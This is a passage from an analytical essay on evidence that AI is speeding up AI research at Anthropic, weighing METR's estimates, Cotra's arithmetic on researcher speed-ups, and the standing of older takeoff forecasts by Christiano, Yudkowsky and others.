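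At that rate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

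With only a few data points, a one-time jump in AI capabilities can be hard to tell apart from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose an index of capabilities normally rises by 10 points a year. If one model adds an extra 10 points at once and the old rate then resumes, the index is up 20 points after one year and 30 after two. If the rate doubles instead, the index is also up 20 points after one year, but 40 after two.

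Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks AI progress has accelerated. He says someone who looked only at public models could argue that scores instead jumped once, when Anthropic released its Mythos model, and that progress was about as fast afterwards as before. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, because their scores continue to rise at the faster rate. If he is right, the best current evidence is for an acceleration without a jump. It also suggests that the public could one day see a jump that developers don't, if a company kept improving its models for a year without releasing any.

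### How far AI speeds up AI research

METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80 per cent, though it calls this very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is true, one laboratory's discoveries would help its rivals, as Hanson expected. But a company can also try to keep its discoveries secret and keep more of the gains for itself.

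If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers' own work by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates roughly how much, assuming that better software normally supplies half of AI progress and more computing power supplies the other half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that thinking and experiments matter about equally. The researchers' own work then has to go nine times as fast to make software improve three times as fast.

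Cotra allows for a speed-up of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. But the result is very sensitive to METR's figure. If the overall pace has risen 1.4 times instead of doubling, software only has to improve 1.8 times as fast, and researchers only have to work about 3.2 times as fast, before any allowance for harder discoveries. Squaring the software speed-up to get the researchers' speed-up also depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle with the data they had.

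To speed up research tenfold, AI would have to help with nearly everything researchers do. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks implies that work AI can't speed up could have taken at most a tenth of their time beforehand. In the discussion of an estimate by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, one participant said that faster coding made it possible to test more product ideas, but that good ones turned up about as often as before. In its own tests, Epoch also found weaknesses in AI that would hold research back, such as poor judgment about which findings matter.

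Direct experiments are still small. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, gave researchers eight hours to speed up a model-training program and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. The study covered one task with a clear measure of success, and it compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much faster researchers are with either model than without AI.

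Even people close to the research had expected less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt, who had criticized Byrnes's forecast of a sudden takeoff, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a separate 2026 report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July.

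Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation, in which each gain in speed brings the next one sooner, leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in that time, though Anthropic removed its analysis of bottlenecks from the public report. But one year of faster progress doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. Earlier in 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to research was rising but still well below the level needed for that.

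This acceleration came about through human researchers at Anthropic using AI to write code, run experiments and build the next model, which they then train on large numbers of chips. No program has made itself much better by reading and rewriting its own code, as a seed AI would. The evidence so far therefore fits the economists' models of research feedback more closely than it fits a seed AI. It also counts against the view that AI could not speed up its own development much until it matched people at everything.

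### Forecasts that are still open

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People will have useful AI at many levels on the way to superintelligence (Christiano) | True so far |
| AI will gradually take over AI research (Christiano expected this, Yudkowsky doubted it) | Under way at Anthropic, if METR is right |
| Several developers will stay close together (Hanson) | True so far |
| Companies will earn trillions from AI before superintelligence (Christiano expected this, Yudkowsky nearly ruled it out) | Not yet |
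| World output will double in four years before it doubles in one (Christiano thought this probable) | Neither has happened |
| A new, brain-like algorithm will overtake language models within about two years of its first impressive results (Byrnes) | No such algorithm has appeared |
| AI will make more than three years of progress in one (Davidson and Houlden gave this about 60 per cent) | Applies once AI can replace every researcher |
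| A self-improving AI will outgrow everyone else within weeks or hours (Yudkowsky in 2008) | Not seen, but no AI yet improves itself without people |

Christiano has so far done better than Yudkowsky on the central question of whether useful systems would come before very powerful ones. Yudkowsky can reply that he expected a sudden break only at the end. That is consistent with what he said in 2021, but not with his hopes for a seed AI twenty years earlier, when he thought a small team might write the decisive program before useful systems appeared.

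No company is far ahead of the rest. Google and OpenAI reached gold at the Olympiad in the same month. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index, although Fable did much better on Epoch's own work. A lead could still grow if one company's research speeds up before the others'.

AI companies' revenue has grown quickly but is still far below trillions of dollars. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the leading companies' total revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8 times in early 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

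Much of this apparent explosion may come from adding two steady trends together. OpenAI's revenue had been multiplying by three to four each year, and Anthropic's by about ten. Suppose one company starts at $100 million and triples each year while another starts at $10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.6 times in the first year, 4.8 in the second and 6.7 in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Combined growth can stay this fast only while the faster-growing company keeps up its pace.

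AI has hardly affected world output, so Christiano's test of a slow takeoff remains undecided, but it is getting harder to pass. If output grew by 30 per cent in 2027 and 50 per cent in 2028, it would have doubled in the four years since the end of 2024, and a one-year doubling in 2029 would still count as a slow takeoff. If superintelligence instead arrived in 2027, as Cotra's naive extrapolation suggests, and output then doubled during 2028, the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's definition, even if AI's abilities had improved smoothly throughout.
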